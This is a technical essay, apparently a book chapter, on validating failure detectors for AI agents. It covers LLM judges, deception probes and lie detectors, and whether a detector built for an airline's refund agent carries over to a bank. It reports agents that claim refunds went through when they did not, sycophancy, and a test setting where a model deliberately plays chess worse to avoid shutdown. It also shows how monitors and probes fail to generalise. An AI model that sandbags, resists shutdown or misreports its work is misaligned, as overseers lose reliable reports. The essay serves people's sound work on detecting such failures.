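Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test score reflects both the trait it is meant to measure and the method used to measure it. They cite the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, who found in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. He thought this unreasonably high and blamed a "halo", a general impression that spreads to every rating, but he had only common sense to judge the figure by. A high correlation between two ratings can mean that the traits go together or that the method pushes both ratings the same way. To separate these explanations, researchers need to measure at least two traits with at least two methods and tabulate the correlations between all the resulting scores.

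In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, students rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same two traits. The students' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated with each other at 0.74, almost as high as the reliability of either rating. The ratings and the test correlated at only 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. The ratings may have measured little more than how much the students liked each other.

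The bank could make the same kind of table. In this invented example, an LLM judge and human reviewers each score 400 conversations from 0 to 10 for false success and for sycophancy. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which the bank gets by having the judge score the same conversations a second time and a second set of reviewers score them too.

| | Judge: false success | Judge: sycophancy | Reviewers: false success | Reviewers: sycophancy |
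|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: false success | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge: sycophancy | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| Reviewers: false success | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.70) | |
| Reviewers: sycophancy | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | (0.70) |

Campbell and Fiske would first check that the two methods agree about the same failure. They do, at 0.35, which is weak but well above zero. This figure should also be higher than the correlation between different failures scored by different methods. It is, but only by 0.05, which could be chance with 400 conversations. Finally, the judge's false-success score should correlate more strongly with the reviewers' false-success score than with its own sycophancy score. Here the judge fails badly, with 0.35 against 0.70. (Campbell and Fiske also compare the pattern of correlations between traits across methods, but that needs at least three traits.)

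The simplest explanation is that the judge scores both failures from a general impression of each conversation. A muddled, evasive conversation would get high scores for both, and a clear, friendly one would get low scores for both. If the two scores have only this impression in common, and it affects them equally, it accounts for 70% of the variation in each.

### Other explanations for the pattern

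The two failures may really occur together. An agent that gives in to an insistent customer may also tell her that the refund is done, to end the argument. But then the reviewers should find the same link, and their two scores correlate at only 0.25. Part of the difference is noise, since the reviewers are less consistent than the judge. The usual correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

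$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

This raises the reviewers' correlation from 0.25 to 0.36 (0.25/0.70) and the judge's from 0.70 to 0.78 (0.70/0.90). Real co-occurrence of the two failures could therefore explain some of the judge's correlation, but probably not most of it, unless the reviewers are missing one of the failures.

Noise also lowers the agreement between methods. The same correction raises the 0.35 to 0.44, still far below 0.78. The size of this effect depends on the failure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed with each other much less on criteria that need interpretation, such as safety and cultural sensitivity. Sycophancy probably needs more interpretation than false success, because somebody has to decide what the evidence supported.

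Reliability figures can also be misleading. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had a Claude model mark short science answers against ten-item checklists, then computed a common measure of how consistently the ten items ranked the answers. The measure was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, although the model was wrong on 4.7% of items. In simulations at that error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. The correlations in the bank's table similarly depend on the mix of conversations. If half the conversations came from an old agent that did everything badly, any two failures would appear correlated. The bank should therefore also compute the table separately for each agent.

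The judge and the reviewers may have seen different evidence, too. If the reviewers could look up payments and the judge had only the transcript, the judge may have had to rely mostly on a general impression. Giving it the tool calls might fix the problem.

The bank can test the general-impression explanation by planting a false success without sycophancy in some conversations, and sycophancy without a false success in others. If planting only a false success raises the judge's sycophancy score as much as its false-success score, the judge isn't separating the two failures.

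### Judges whose scores move together

Researchers have found the same pattern in real LLM judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes it as a problem of discriminant validity and cites judges that conflate a text's fluency with its relevance. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four judges to compare models' answers to questions from Arena-Hard Auto, a public benchmark. They told the judges to score correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style without mixing the criteria. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges couldn't meaningfully distinguish most of the criteria.

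That conclusion goes beyond their evidence. The study has five traits but only one method, and Campbell and Fiske warned about this kind of incomplete table. A more capable model probably gives answers that are both more correct and more complete, so some of the correlation may be real. Without human scores on the same five criteria, nobody can tell how much. Still, it is hard to believe that style and correctness are nearly interchangeable. The judges were also fairly old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini.

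Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had human scores for comparison. Twelve LLM judges scored 2,377 student essays, some of them on five separate skills. Good writers tend to be good at all five, so he fitted a statistical model that accounts for each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity, and measured halo as the correlation that remained between the skill scores. His planned comparison, in which the humans and the judges scored different essays with different rubrics, suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as trained human raters. When he compared them on the same instrument, no judge had more halo than the higher of the two human raters.

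The bank therefore shouldn't assume that its reviewers are free of the halo effect. It could have different people score the two failures, so that one person's impression of a conversation can't affect both scores.

For the judge, the equivalent is a separate call for each failure, which halved the halo in Sunkavalli's test. Feuer and colleagues also tried scoring each criterion separately, which changed the raw scores a lot but kept the models in the same order. They took this as a sign that scoring everything in one call hadn't caused the problem. Sunkavalli's direct measurement is better evidence, because the ranking of models can stay the same while the criteria become more distinct. Separate calls won't help, though, if the judge forms the same impression each time it reads the conversation.

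### Probes for separate types of deception

Deception is a harder case because it's unclear how many distinct failures the word covers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained probes for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs and forgery. All the probes used the same layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B and were trained on the same factual statements. Only the pair of system prompts differed, with one asking for honesty and the other for a particular type of deception. The paper then correlated the probes' scores across all their test cases.

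| Types of deception | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, pressure to be dishonest | 0.53 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.59 |
| Counterfeit | on its own |

A team that installed the probes for evasion and forgery would therefore be measuring nearly the same thing twice. The researchers suggest that the 16 prompts reach a smaller number of "deceptive intent" directions inside the model. The probes' shared method may also contribute to the overlap, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because seven other probes for harmless behaviour, such as joking and role-play, formed a separate group.

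The paper nevertheless argues for targeted detectors. Across ten test sets, a probe trained with a generic pair of honest and deceptive prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe for all ten averaged 0.721, and choosing the best type-specific probe for each set raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on questions from MASK, where AUROC rose from 0.374 (worse than chance) to 0.697. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX. The generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies didn't.

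The 0.797 is too optimistic, because the researchers chose each winning probe after seeing the results, and the best of many probes looks good partly by luck. To check this, they chose the best probe on half of a test set, and it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new test cases for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the generic one for 12 types and was among the top three for 8, compared with about 3 by chance. On several types, including evasion and forgery, many of the other probes also did well. The probes are therefore partly specialised, but a high score from the "forgery" probe is weak evidence of forgery in particular.

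### Why agreement between detectors can prove little

Suppose the bank runs the airline's classifier and an LLM judge on the same conversations, and they agree on 95% of them. If the airline trained the classifier on that judge's verdicts, this agreement isn't convergent evidence. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a scale, where agreement is evidence of reliability if the methods are very similar and of validity if they are very different. Agreement between two detectors that share training data, labels or a base model is closer to the reliability end.

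There is a way to estimate how much independent evidence a panel of detectors provides. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. (Some of these may be errors in the answer key.)

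Using different base models makes judges' errors less correlated, but not independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Error correlations were 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges trained from the same Qwen model that differed only in random seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Detectors that work differently can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, without written reasoning. On the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. On every set of criteria with graded levels, Jev and the LLM judges agreed more with each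 other than with the human labels. Some of the disagreement with the human labels may have arisen because the labelers followed conventions that the written criteria left out.

An AI judge and a human can also agree partly because both respond to surface features such as length and layout. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simple model that uses only the surface form of a text. It reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67% of the human votes in one of them.

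The payment records are the bank's most independent check for false success. Sycophancy has no such record, so human reviewers are probably the best alternative. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main standard for rating models' personalities, because LLM judges may share biases with the models they rate. Disagreement is informative even between similar detectors, because if two of them disagree about whether a refund went through, at least one is wrong.

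### When a general detector is enough

Some teams may not need a detector that separates failures. If a bank wants its reviewers to read the 50 worst conversations each day, it doesn't much matter whether the agent lied about a refund or gave in to a customer. A general detector is cheaper to maintain than a separate one for each failure, and it may catch failures that nobody thought to list. Cooney and colleagues express a version of this view in their weak hope that lie detectors could be useful in audits even if they pick up general misbehaviour. Campbell and Fiske's position is also compatible with it, since they say that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure. A general impression that distorts a measure of sycophancy may still help a team choose which conversations to review.

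This argument is good as long as the detector's name matches what it measures. Suppose that of 100 alarms labelled "false success", 40 are false successes, 35 are sycophancy and 25 are sound conversations. The detector's precision is 40% for false success and 75% for either failure. If the engineers then eliminate the false successes, the detector still raises 60 alarms, and a manager who believes the label will conclude that the fix mostly failed. If the label were "possible misbehaviour", she would know to check what the remaining alarms contain.

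A detector of general misbehaviour also needs evidence that it measures misbehaviour. Campbell and Fiske discuss tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each given with verbal and with pictorial questions. All four scores shared about 61% of the consistent variation. This shared variation could have reflected practical experience or skill at multiple-choice tests, and Campbell and Fiske considered it uninterpretable without more varied traits and methods. The generic probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* has a similar problem, because it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. The bank's general detector should therefore give low scores to odd or unpleasant conversations in which the agent does nothing wrong, such as one where it correctly refuses a refund to a furious customer.

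## Whether the link between score and failure survives a change of setting

The fourth premise of the argument for reuse is that the link between score and failure also holds in the target setting. Even if the airline's classifier has passed every test so far, all the evidence comes from the airline, and almost all of the classifier's input at the bank will be different.

### Four ways a setting can change

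Let $x$ be what the detector observes about a case, such as the logged transcript, and let $y$ be 1 if the case is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Each setting has its own joint distribution of the two, which can be split in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

A distribution shift is any difference between two settings in this distribution.

The cases can change, which changes $P(x)$. The bank has conversations in Spanish and conversations about disputed card payments, and the airline had neither. The classifier has no weights for Spanish words, so it gives most Spanish conversations nearly the same score. It fails on them even if a Spanish conversation is just as likely to contain a false claim as its English translation.

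The base rate $P(y)$ can change. Suppose it falls from 5% at the airline to 0.5% at the bank, while the mix of conversations among failures, and among non-failures, stays the same. The AUROC stays the same too, since it doesn't depend on how common failures are. But the change in base rate also changes $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of failure given the conversation. At the airline, 39 of the 139 test conversations with an apology contained a false claim, or 28%. At the bank, only 3.6% of conversations with an apology would contain one.

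The relation $P(y \mid x)$ can also change for other reasons. At the airline, "I've submitted your refund" follows a successful tool call, and the money arrives. At the bank, the agent may write the same sentence after the same tool response, but the second system may then drop the request. The customer is therefore less likely to get her refund, even though the conversation looks the same.

Finally, the log can change. The bank masks names and amounts, so "a refund of $120" becomes "a refund of [AMOUNT]". Its agent may behave exactly as the airline's does, but the classifier receives different text. A log can also leave out evidence the detector needs. For example, Ghafouri's judges flagged far more correct runs when they weren't given the tool calls.

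### What unlabelled conversations can reveal

On its first day the bank has plenty of transcripts and no labels. It can compare the transcripts with the airline's, for example by training another classifier to guess which company a conversation came from. If that classifier does no better than chance, the two sets are alike in the features it uses. Here it would succeed easily, because bank customers don't talk about flights, but the engineers still wouldn't know whether that difference affects the detection of false claims.

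No such comparison can reveal a change that affects only $P(y \mid x)$. For example, two banks could have identical transcripts, in which the agent says in 100 of 1,000 conversations that it has submitted a refund. If one bank's approval system pays all 100 and the other's silently drops 40, any statistic computed from the transcripts is still the same for both banks, so no test on transcripts can tell them apart, however many transcripts it uses. The engineers have to either collect labels by checking the payment records or assume something, such as that the approval system works as documented.

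A change in the share of conversations that the classifier flags is similarly ambiguous, because either the agent or the classifier may have changed. The classifier flagged 13.5% of the airline's test conversations. Suppose that share rises to 20.5%. If sensitivity and specificity are still 80% and 90%, the agent has got worse, and the base rate of failure has tripled to 15%. But if the base rate and sensitivity haven't changed, the classifier has got worse, and its false-alarm rate has risen from 10% to about 17%.

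A drift alarm automates comparisons of this kind and goes off when recent cases differ from earlier ones. It can stay silent while a detector gets worse, as a study of agents' tool use illustrates. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduce each step of a run to one of a few dozen activities at most, such as the name of the tool the agent called. They then build a map of which activity follows which. A new run "replays" on the map to the extent that its steps follow transitions the map contains. To predict failure, they measure how surprising the run is,

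$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{p_1}+\log_2\frac{1}{p_2}+\dots+\log_2\frac{1}{p_T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $p_t$ is the estimated probability of step $t$, given the agent's position on the map. A classifier combines this with other features, such as error rates and message lengths at each position.

Cho and colleagues used runs by four models on three suites of customer-service tasks. They built the map and the classifier from one model's runs, then tested them on that model and on the other three.

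| Task suite | Replay, another model's runs | AUROC, same model | AUROC, another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.962 | 0.926 | 0.773 |
| Retail | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| Telecom | 0.990 | 0.956 | 0.905 |

The average loss was between 0.05 and 0.15, and scores for single pairs of models ranged from 0.54 to 0.99. But replay stayed above 0.96, so an alarm for unfamiliar steps would have had little to detect. An alarm based on how often each transition occurs might have detected more, since the models differ in those frequencies. The replay test is poor at detecting a loss of accuracy, but it is good at detecting a new kind of task: runs from an entirely different dataset score 0.51 at most.

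Drift can also be harmless. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. In simulation, they dimmed the lights, moved the camera, and recoloured objects and walls. They chose the wall change because it barely affected how often the robot succeeded. An alarm for unusual images could reasonably go off at the new walls, even though the robot would succeed about as often as before.

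One of the monitors retrained itself on recent runs whenever a drift test fired. On all five test suites, it ranked failures worse than an otherwise identical monitor that never changed, for example 0.656 against 0.707 on the main suite. Some of the drift alarms may have been correct, since most of the changes did matter. The monitor probably did worse because retraining replaced everything it had learned with a fit to a small number of recent runs. Another monitor scored how far the robot's internal state was from its states in earlier successful runs. It was the best of the compared monitors on one suite, at 0.805, but worse than the unchanged monitor on two others, so whether unusual behaviour predicted failure depended on the tasks.

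The bank can use a drift alarm to decide when to label more conversations, but it can't treat the lack of an alarm as evidence that the classifier still works.

### Building and reading a transfer table

A team with labels from several settings can measure transfer directly. It splits each setting's labelled cases into training and test sets, and trains one detector per setting. The team must make every choice about a detector, including which model layer a probe reads, using only data from that detector's own setting. It then tests each detector on every setting's test set and records the results in a table with a row for each training setting and a column for each test setting.

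Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, did this for linear probes on Google's Gemma 3 models. One dataset contains factual questions that a model answered under instructions to be honest or to give false answers. Another contains role-play in which a character deceives someone, and the third contains cases from MASK in which the model's answer contradicts its estimated belief. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters:

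| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains ordinary held-out results, which show what is achievable in each setting. If a detector trained on role-play had scored only 0.6 on role-play, another detector's low score in that column might just mean that the cases are hard. All three diagonal scores are perfect, so the low scores in the other cells come from the change of setting.

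An AUROC well below 0.5 means something different from one near 0.5. The probe trained on MASK had an AUROC of 0.502 on role-play, which is no better than guessing. The probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, so it ranked most pairs backwards, as Jayabahu's probes did with rivals. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.853, but one would need labels from MASK to know to do this. The same training and test data gave an AUROC of 0.753 on the 12-billion-parameter model, where reversing the scores would make the ranking worse.

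Transfer can also depend on the direction. The role-play probe scored 0.774 on factual questions, while the factual probe scored 0.460 on role-play. So if the bank hears that another bank's detector worked at an airline, it can't conclude that the airline's detector will work at a bank. Averaging the six cells off the diagonal hides this difference, along with the larger successes and reversals, because the result is 0.418, which looks slightly worse than guessing.

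Kumar's probes may score low on a new dataset because they read the layer that was best for their original one. Retraining them at the best layer for the target dataset didn't improve the average in either of the two largest models. This check deserves limited weight, though, because Kumar gives a starting average of 0.602 for the 27-billion-parameter model, but the cells of the table average 0.418.

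Kumar concludes that the probes' high scores on the diagonal more likely come from detecting the instruction to deceive than the deception itself. In 29% to 41% of the factual cases labelled deceptive, the model answered correctly despite its instructions to lie. In the two models Kumar checked, the probes scored these cases just like the ones where the model did lie, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both groups. If Kumar is right, each of the three probes in the table may have learned the prompts of one dataset rather than a general deception score that could transfer.

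It helps to add a row for a detector not trained in any of the settings, such as an LLM with a simple prompt. If a trained detector scores 0.72 in a new setting and the prompted LLM scores 0.71, almost none of what the trained detector learned has carried over.

### Lie detectors on unfamiliar kinds of lie

Such a baseline is important in the largest of these studies, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) carried out with Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They tested whether earlier lie detectors failed in new settings because they were trained on lies that the model had not written itself. To do this, they built 12 settings in which models lie without being told to, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models.

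In one setting, a model reads in its instructions that its developers will shut it down if its chess rating goes above 1200, and it then picks a worse move than it otherwise would. In another, the prompt contains example questions with a star beside each correct answer, followed by a question with a star beside a wrong answer. The model chooses the starred answer and justifies the choice without mentioning the star. Other settings include factual lies under pressure, role-play and several forms of sycophancy.

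The researchers' first labels came from simple signals, such as whether an answer changed under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with access to the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed, mostly in the sycophancy settings. A hint about the user's opinion can move a model's answer at random in either direction, but the original rule counted every move towards the user as a lie. The researchers chose GPT-5 because it agreed best with a human annotator, although she labelled only five or ten examples of each kind. They say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

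They then trained Gemma 3 27B to answer whether it had lied with a single letter, A for yes or B for no. The training data covered half the kinds of lie, and the test used both halves, with equal numbers of lies and truthful replies. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds it included. On the other kinds, AUROC levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely above the model's score with a prompt and no training. Most of the gain came from the first 400 examples. Neither more training nor combining more kinds of lie closed the gap.

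Results varied a lot between pairs of settings. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms. A detector trained on models denying an ability that involved ASCII text also worked on the chess cases, where models underperform on purpose. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie mostly failed on deliberate underperformance, and training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did.

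The ASCII and chess pair doesn't settle this, because a model hides an ability in both settings, so they share a kind of deception as well as a surface form. The failure to transfer between factual lies and role-play is even harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Both sets of scenarios come from MASK, and the factual ones also give the model a role, such as speaking for a family, so they look fairly similar. The researchers don't report a numerical measure of surface similarity, which would be needed to test the claim across all 12 settings.

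#### Three rival explanations

One of three possible reasons the researchers suggest for the failed transfer is that a model may be unable to tell why it gave an answer. In the star setting, the star determines the choice, but the model may construct its explanation from the question alone. The explanation would then be an honest guess, and training the model to report the lie would mean training it to report something it doesn't know. In support, the researchers found that models detect lies better when asked whether an AI in a transcript lied than when asked "Did you lie?" But they also suggest that a model asked about itself may be reluctant to drop a role it is playing, which would produce the same result.

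Some of the lies may also have been reflexes. In the setting where a model judges text differently when it is presented as the model's own, GPT-5's review left 46% of labels unstable. A detector trained on those labels may have learned to recognise agreement. Finally, the context may have changed what the model believed. A model playing a company spokesperson may believe the company's account of a product recall while it is in the role. If so, its statement isn't a lie, and the detector has learned to spot a change of context.

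The last two explanations concern the labels, a problem Smith and colleagues raised about tests of deception in general. A low score in any transfer table can mean either that the detector doesn't recognise the failure in the new setting or that the two settings' labels record different things. If a detector learned from real lies but is tested on data that labels sincere statements as lies, a low score doesn't show that it fails to recognise lies.

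#### What large models can do without training

Larger models given only a prompt often did better than the trained detectors. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, reached 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80 before training, depending on the kind of lie and the prompt, and smaller models were near chance. The transcripts evidently contain enough information to identify most of the cases labelled as lies, so the trained detectors can't have failed mainly because evidence was missing. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that training taught their detectors to match patterns without improving their general ability to detect lies, and may even have damaged it.

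The 0.98 may be too high. GPT-5 produced the labels by reading the same conversations, so part of the score may come from the two models making similar judgments. Some scenarios also openly instruct the model to lie, and Qwen seems to have judged its own lies, which may be easier to spot than Gemma's. A prompted model can also do badly in other settings. The judges that Advani tried were poor at detecting false success, even with the full task specification, and the judge in Cooney and colleagues' study did worse on trained lies than on prompted ones. The bank might still try a large prompted model alongside the airline's classifier, since it would need the same labelled conversations to test either.

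### Agent failures on new tasks and new models

Advani's study of false success comes closest to the airline's problem. It used tau2-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks, with agents based on eight families of models. By holding out different parts of the data, it separates several changes that happen together when a company reuses a detector. These are the results for the simple linear classifier:

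| What is new in the test conversations | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the conversations | 0.913 |
| The agent's model | 0.904 |
| The tasks | 0.849 |
| The domain, airline or retail | 0.696 |

Changing the model made almost no difference, but changing the domain lowered performance by more than 0.2. Two more complex classifiers did slightly worse across domains, at 0.665 and 0.660. Removing names and other entities from the text didn't help, so the classifier must depend on other differences in wording. Advani labelled the failures in both domains with the same set of phrases, such as "has been refunded", after checking the outcome in the database. The labels should therefore mean much the same in both domains, which makes a change in the labels a less likely explanation here than it was for lies.

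Advani also trained a classifier on 2024 conversations by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested it on the newer models, where it scored between 0.68 and 0.73. The older conversations came from an earlier version of the benchmark, so the drop can't be attributed to the change of models alone. Given the other results, the change of benchmark plausibly caused much of the drop.

Adding 10 labelled false successes and 10 labelled honest failures (conversations in which the agent failed and said so) from the new domain raised the linear classifier's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.74, and adding 100 of each raised it to 0.83. But the same additions made a classifier based on decision trees worse. Its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.51 with 50 of each and was 0.54 with 100. Advani thinks it overfitted to the few new examples. A team that adapts a detector this way therefore has to set aside some labelled cases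 from the new domain to check that the adaptation worked. At the bank, where false claims are rare, finding 100 of them would mean labelling about 20,000 conversations.

Switching to new models lowered scores more in two other tests. Advani's detector uses only the sequence of calls to other programs. On AppWorld, a set of tasks for coding agents, it scored 0.953 on new tasks and 0.856 on new models. Cho and colleagues' detectors, which also rely heavily on sequences of actions, scored 0.05 to 0.15 lower when moved between models.

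One possible reason is the number of models each detector was trained on. Advani's text classifier was trained on seven model families and tested on an eighth, while the AppWorld detector was trained on three and Cho and colleagues' detectors on one. The loss grows roughly as the number of training models falls. However, the text classifier also uses wording, while the others use mainly actions, and models may differ more in how they act than in how they write to customers. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to train the same detector on one, three and seven models.

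### Whether varied training data restores transfer

Kumar tested the effect of variety more directly by having the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and Shakespeare. Probes trained on plain answers were almost perfect on other plain answers, but on the styled answers their average AUROC was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar suggests that the larger model followed the style instructions more faithfully and so removed more of the cues the probes had learned.

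Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested new probes on the other four. The new probes averaged 0.979 on the smaller model and 0.983 on the larger. Adding the four styles seemed to raise the larger model's score from chance to nearly perfect.

Most of that rise seems to come from Kumar's choice of a new layer of the larger model for the second experiment. At this layer, a probe trained only on plain answers scored 0.921 on the same four styles, so adding styles to the training data accounts for about 0.06 of the improvement. The gain from adding styles was about the same on the smaller model. The varied data may also have improved the choice of layer, since Kumar made it while training on them. Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence that something in the larger model's activations survives a change of style than that varied training is needed to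 find it.

The result also covers only a limited kind of change, because every style had the same two kinds of instruction, one to be honest and one to deceive. The earlier check suggests that the probes detect those instructions. A probe trained on several styles can learn to ignore style and use what the styles have in common. Hopkins and colleagues mixed kinds of lie in training, and it didn't help. Perhaps their 12 settings have no common signal that the training could find, especially if some of the cases aren't lies. Varied training examples can help only if the failure leaves a similar trace in all of them.

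For the airline, this would mean training the classifier on conversations from several products and testing it on another. Training on conversations from one product in ten tones would help the classifier with a chattier agent, but probably not with disputed card payments.

### Robot monitors under new control policies

The evidence so far doesn't establish that robot monitors are more likely to carry over to new settings, even though a dropped cup looks much the same whichever program controls the arm. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms controlled by four vision-language-action models. Partway through each sequence, the robot switched to a new task with its own version of the model. The monitor's AUROC was 0.62 on the task it was trained on and 0.536 after the switch. The monitor takes the control model's activations as input, so it faced the same difficulty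 as a probe does when a developer updates the underlying language model.

A monitor that started with the same network but kept learning did better, averaging 0.656 after the switch. After each run, it refit only its last layer, using whether the run succeeded or failed. A monitor that knew when the switch happened and restarted from scratch averaged 0.613. In this exploratory comparison, the older layers remained useful even though the old scores were almost worthless. The learning settings also carried over from simulation to the real robots, but the trained weights did not.

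A drift alarm again helped little. The version that retrained after a drift test had exactly the same AUROC as the unchanged monitor for three of the four control models. The test presumably never fired early enough to affect the results, although both the task and the model's weights had changed.

In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) built a monitor with two parts. One recognises visible signs of failure from camera images alone, and the other predicts where a proposed movement will lead. The monitor had the best combined score for accuracy and early warning in all four of their simulated tests, each with a different pairing of control model and tasks. Because the visual part doesn't need the control model's activations, an operator could run it unchanged on another model. But Liu and colleagues trained their monitor on successes and failures of the same control model that it then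 monitored. Their results therefore support reusing the method with new training data each time, rather than reusing a trained monitor.

If the bank's payment records eventually show how each refund ended, the bank could follow Jadhav and colleagues and update the classifier from those outcomes instead of relying on the airline's weights. But a robot's outcome is known after each run, while the bank might wait days, and an operator looking for lies may never learn the outcome.

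### What separates the detectors that transfer

Detectors seem to do better on familiar material, but familiarity doesn't guarantee that they will stay accurate. Advani's classifier did well with new models that handled the same kinds of request, and badly when the requests changed. In Cho and colleagues' study, the agents took almost entirely familiar steps on the airline tasks, yet the detectors lost more accuracy there than on either of the other suites. A team can compare transcripts to see whether a new setting looks familiar, but it needs labels to check whether failures still differ from successes in the same way.

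The causal account of validity suggests that it is better to ask whether the failure leaves the same evidence in both settings. A false refund claim conflicts with the payment records at both the airline and the bank, so a check that compares the claim with the records should still work at the bank if engineers connect it to the right tables and decide how to treat pending refunds. The wording of the agent's last message has no such fixed connection to the missing money. When mistakes would have serious consequences, Advani also recommends checking claims against the state of the system, but didn't test whether such checks transfer.

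These explanations are still hypotheses, because the studies differ in the failure they examine, the detector they use and the size of the change in setting. The bank could test them on its own case by changing one thing at a time. In a test copy of the airline's system, the bank's engineers could run the bank's new model on the airline's old refund tasks, and then run the airline's model on the bank's tasks. If the classifier does well in the first test and badly in the second, the engineers would need examples of the bank's tasks. They could then mask the names and amounts in the airline's transcripts to measure the effect of logging alone.

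Until it has such results, the bank has little reason to expect more than the 0.69 that Advani found between airline and retail. The airline and retail conversations came from the same benchmark, with the same models and log format. The bank would change all three and add a second language.

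## Whether thresholds, alarms and counts keep their meaning

Suppose the airline's classifier ranks the bank's conversations well, so that false refund claims usually score higher than sound conversations. The bank still has to choose the threshold score for raising an alarm and know what share of its alarms will be real. The fifth premise of the argument for reuse is that the threshold and the error rates hold closely enough for the intended use.

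### Precision when failures become rarer

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. Of all cases, a share $\pi s$ are failures that the detector flags, and a share $(1-\pi)(1-c)$ are false alarms. Precision is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

Suppose the airline's improved classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the airline tests it in a month when 10% of conversations contain a false claim. At the bank, only 1% do. The bank's conversations may also be harder to classify. Suppose that, among conversations without false claims, the classifier raises false alarms on 5% of those about simple refunds and 25% of those about disputed card payments. If the bank has equal numbers of each, the classifier's specificity there is 85%.

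| 10,000 conversations | Failures flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, base rate 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| Bank, base rate 1%, same error rates | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Bank, base rate 1%, specificity 85% | 90 | 1,485 | 6% |

The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds of failure before the alarm multiplied by $s/(1-c)$. That factor is 18 with the airline's error rates and 6 with the bank's. When failures are rare, cutting false alarms raises precision much more than catching more failures does. With the airline's error rates and the bank's base rate, increasing sensitivity to 100% would raise precision only from 15% to 17%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 27%.

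Whether 6% is good enough depends on what the bank does after an alarm. A reviewer who reads only flagged conversations would find a false claim in about one in 18, compared with one in 100 if she picked conversations at random. But if the bank holds back every flagged reply, it will delay 1,485 sound replies to stop 90 false ones.

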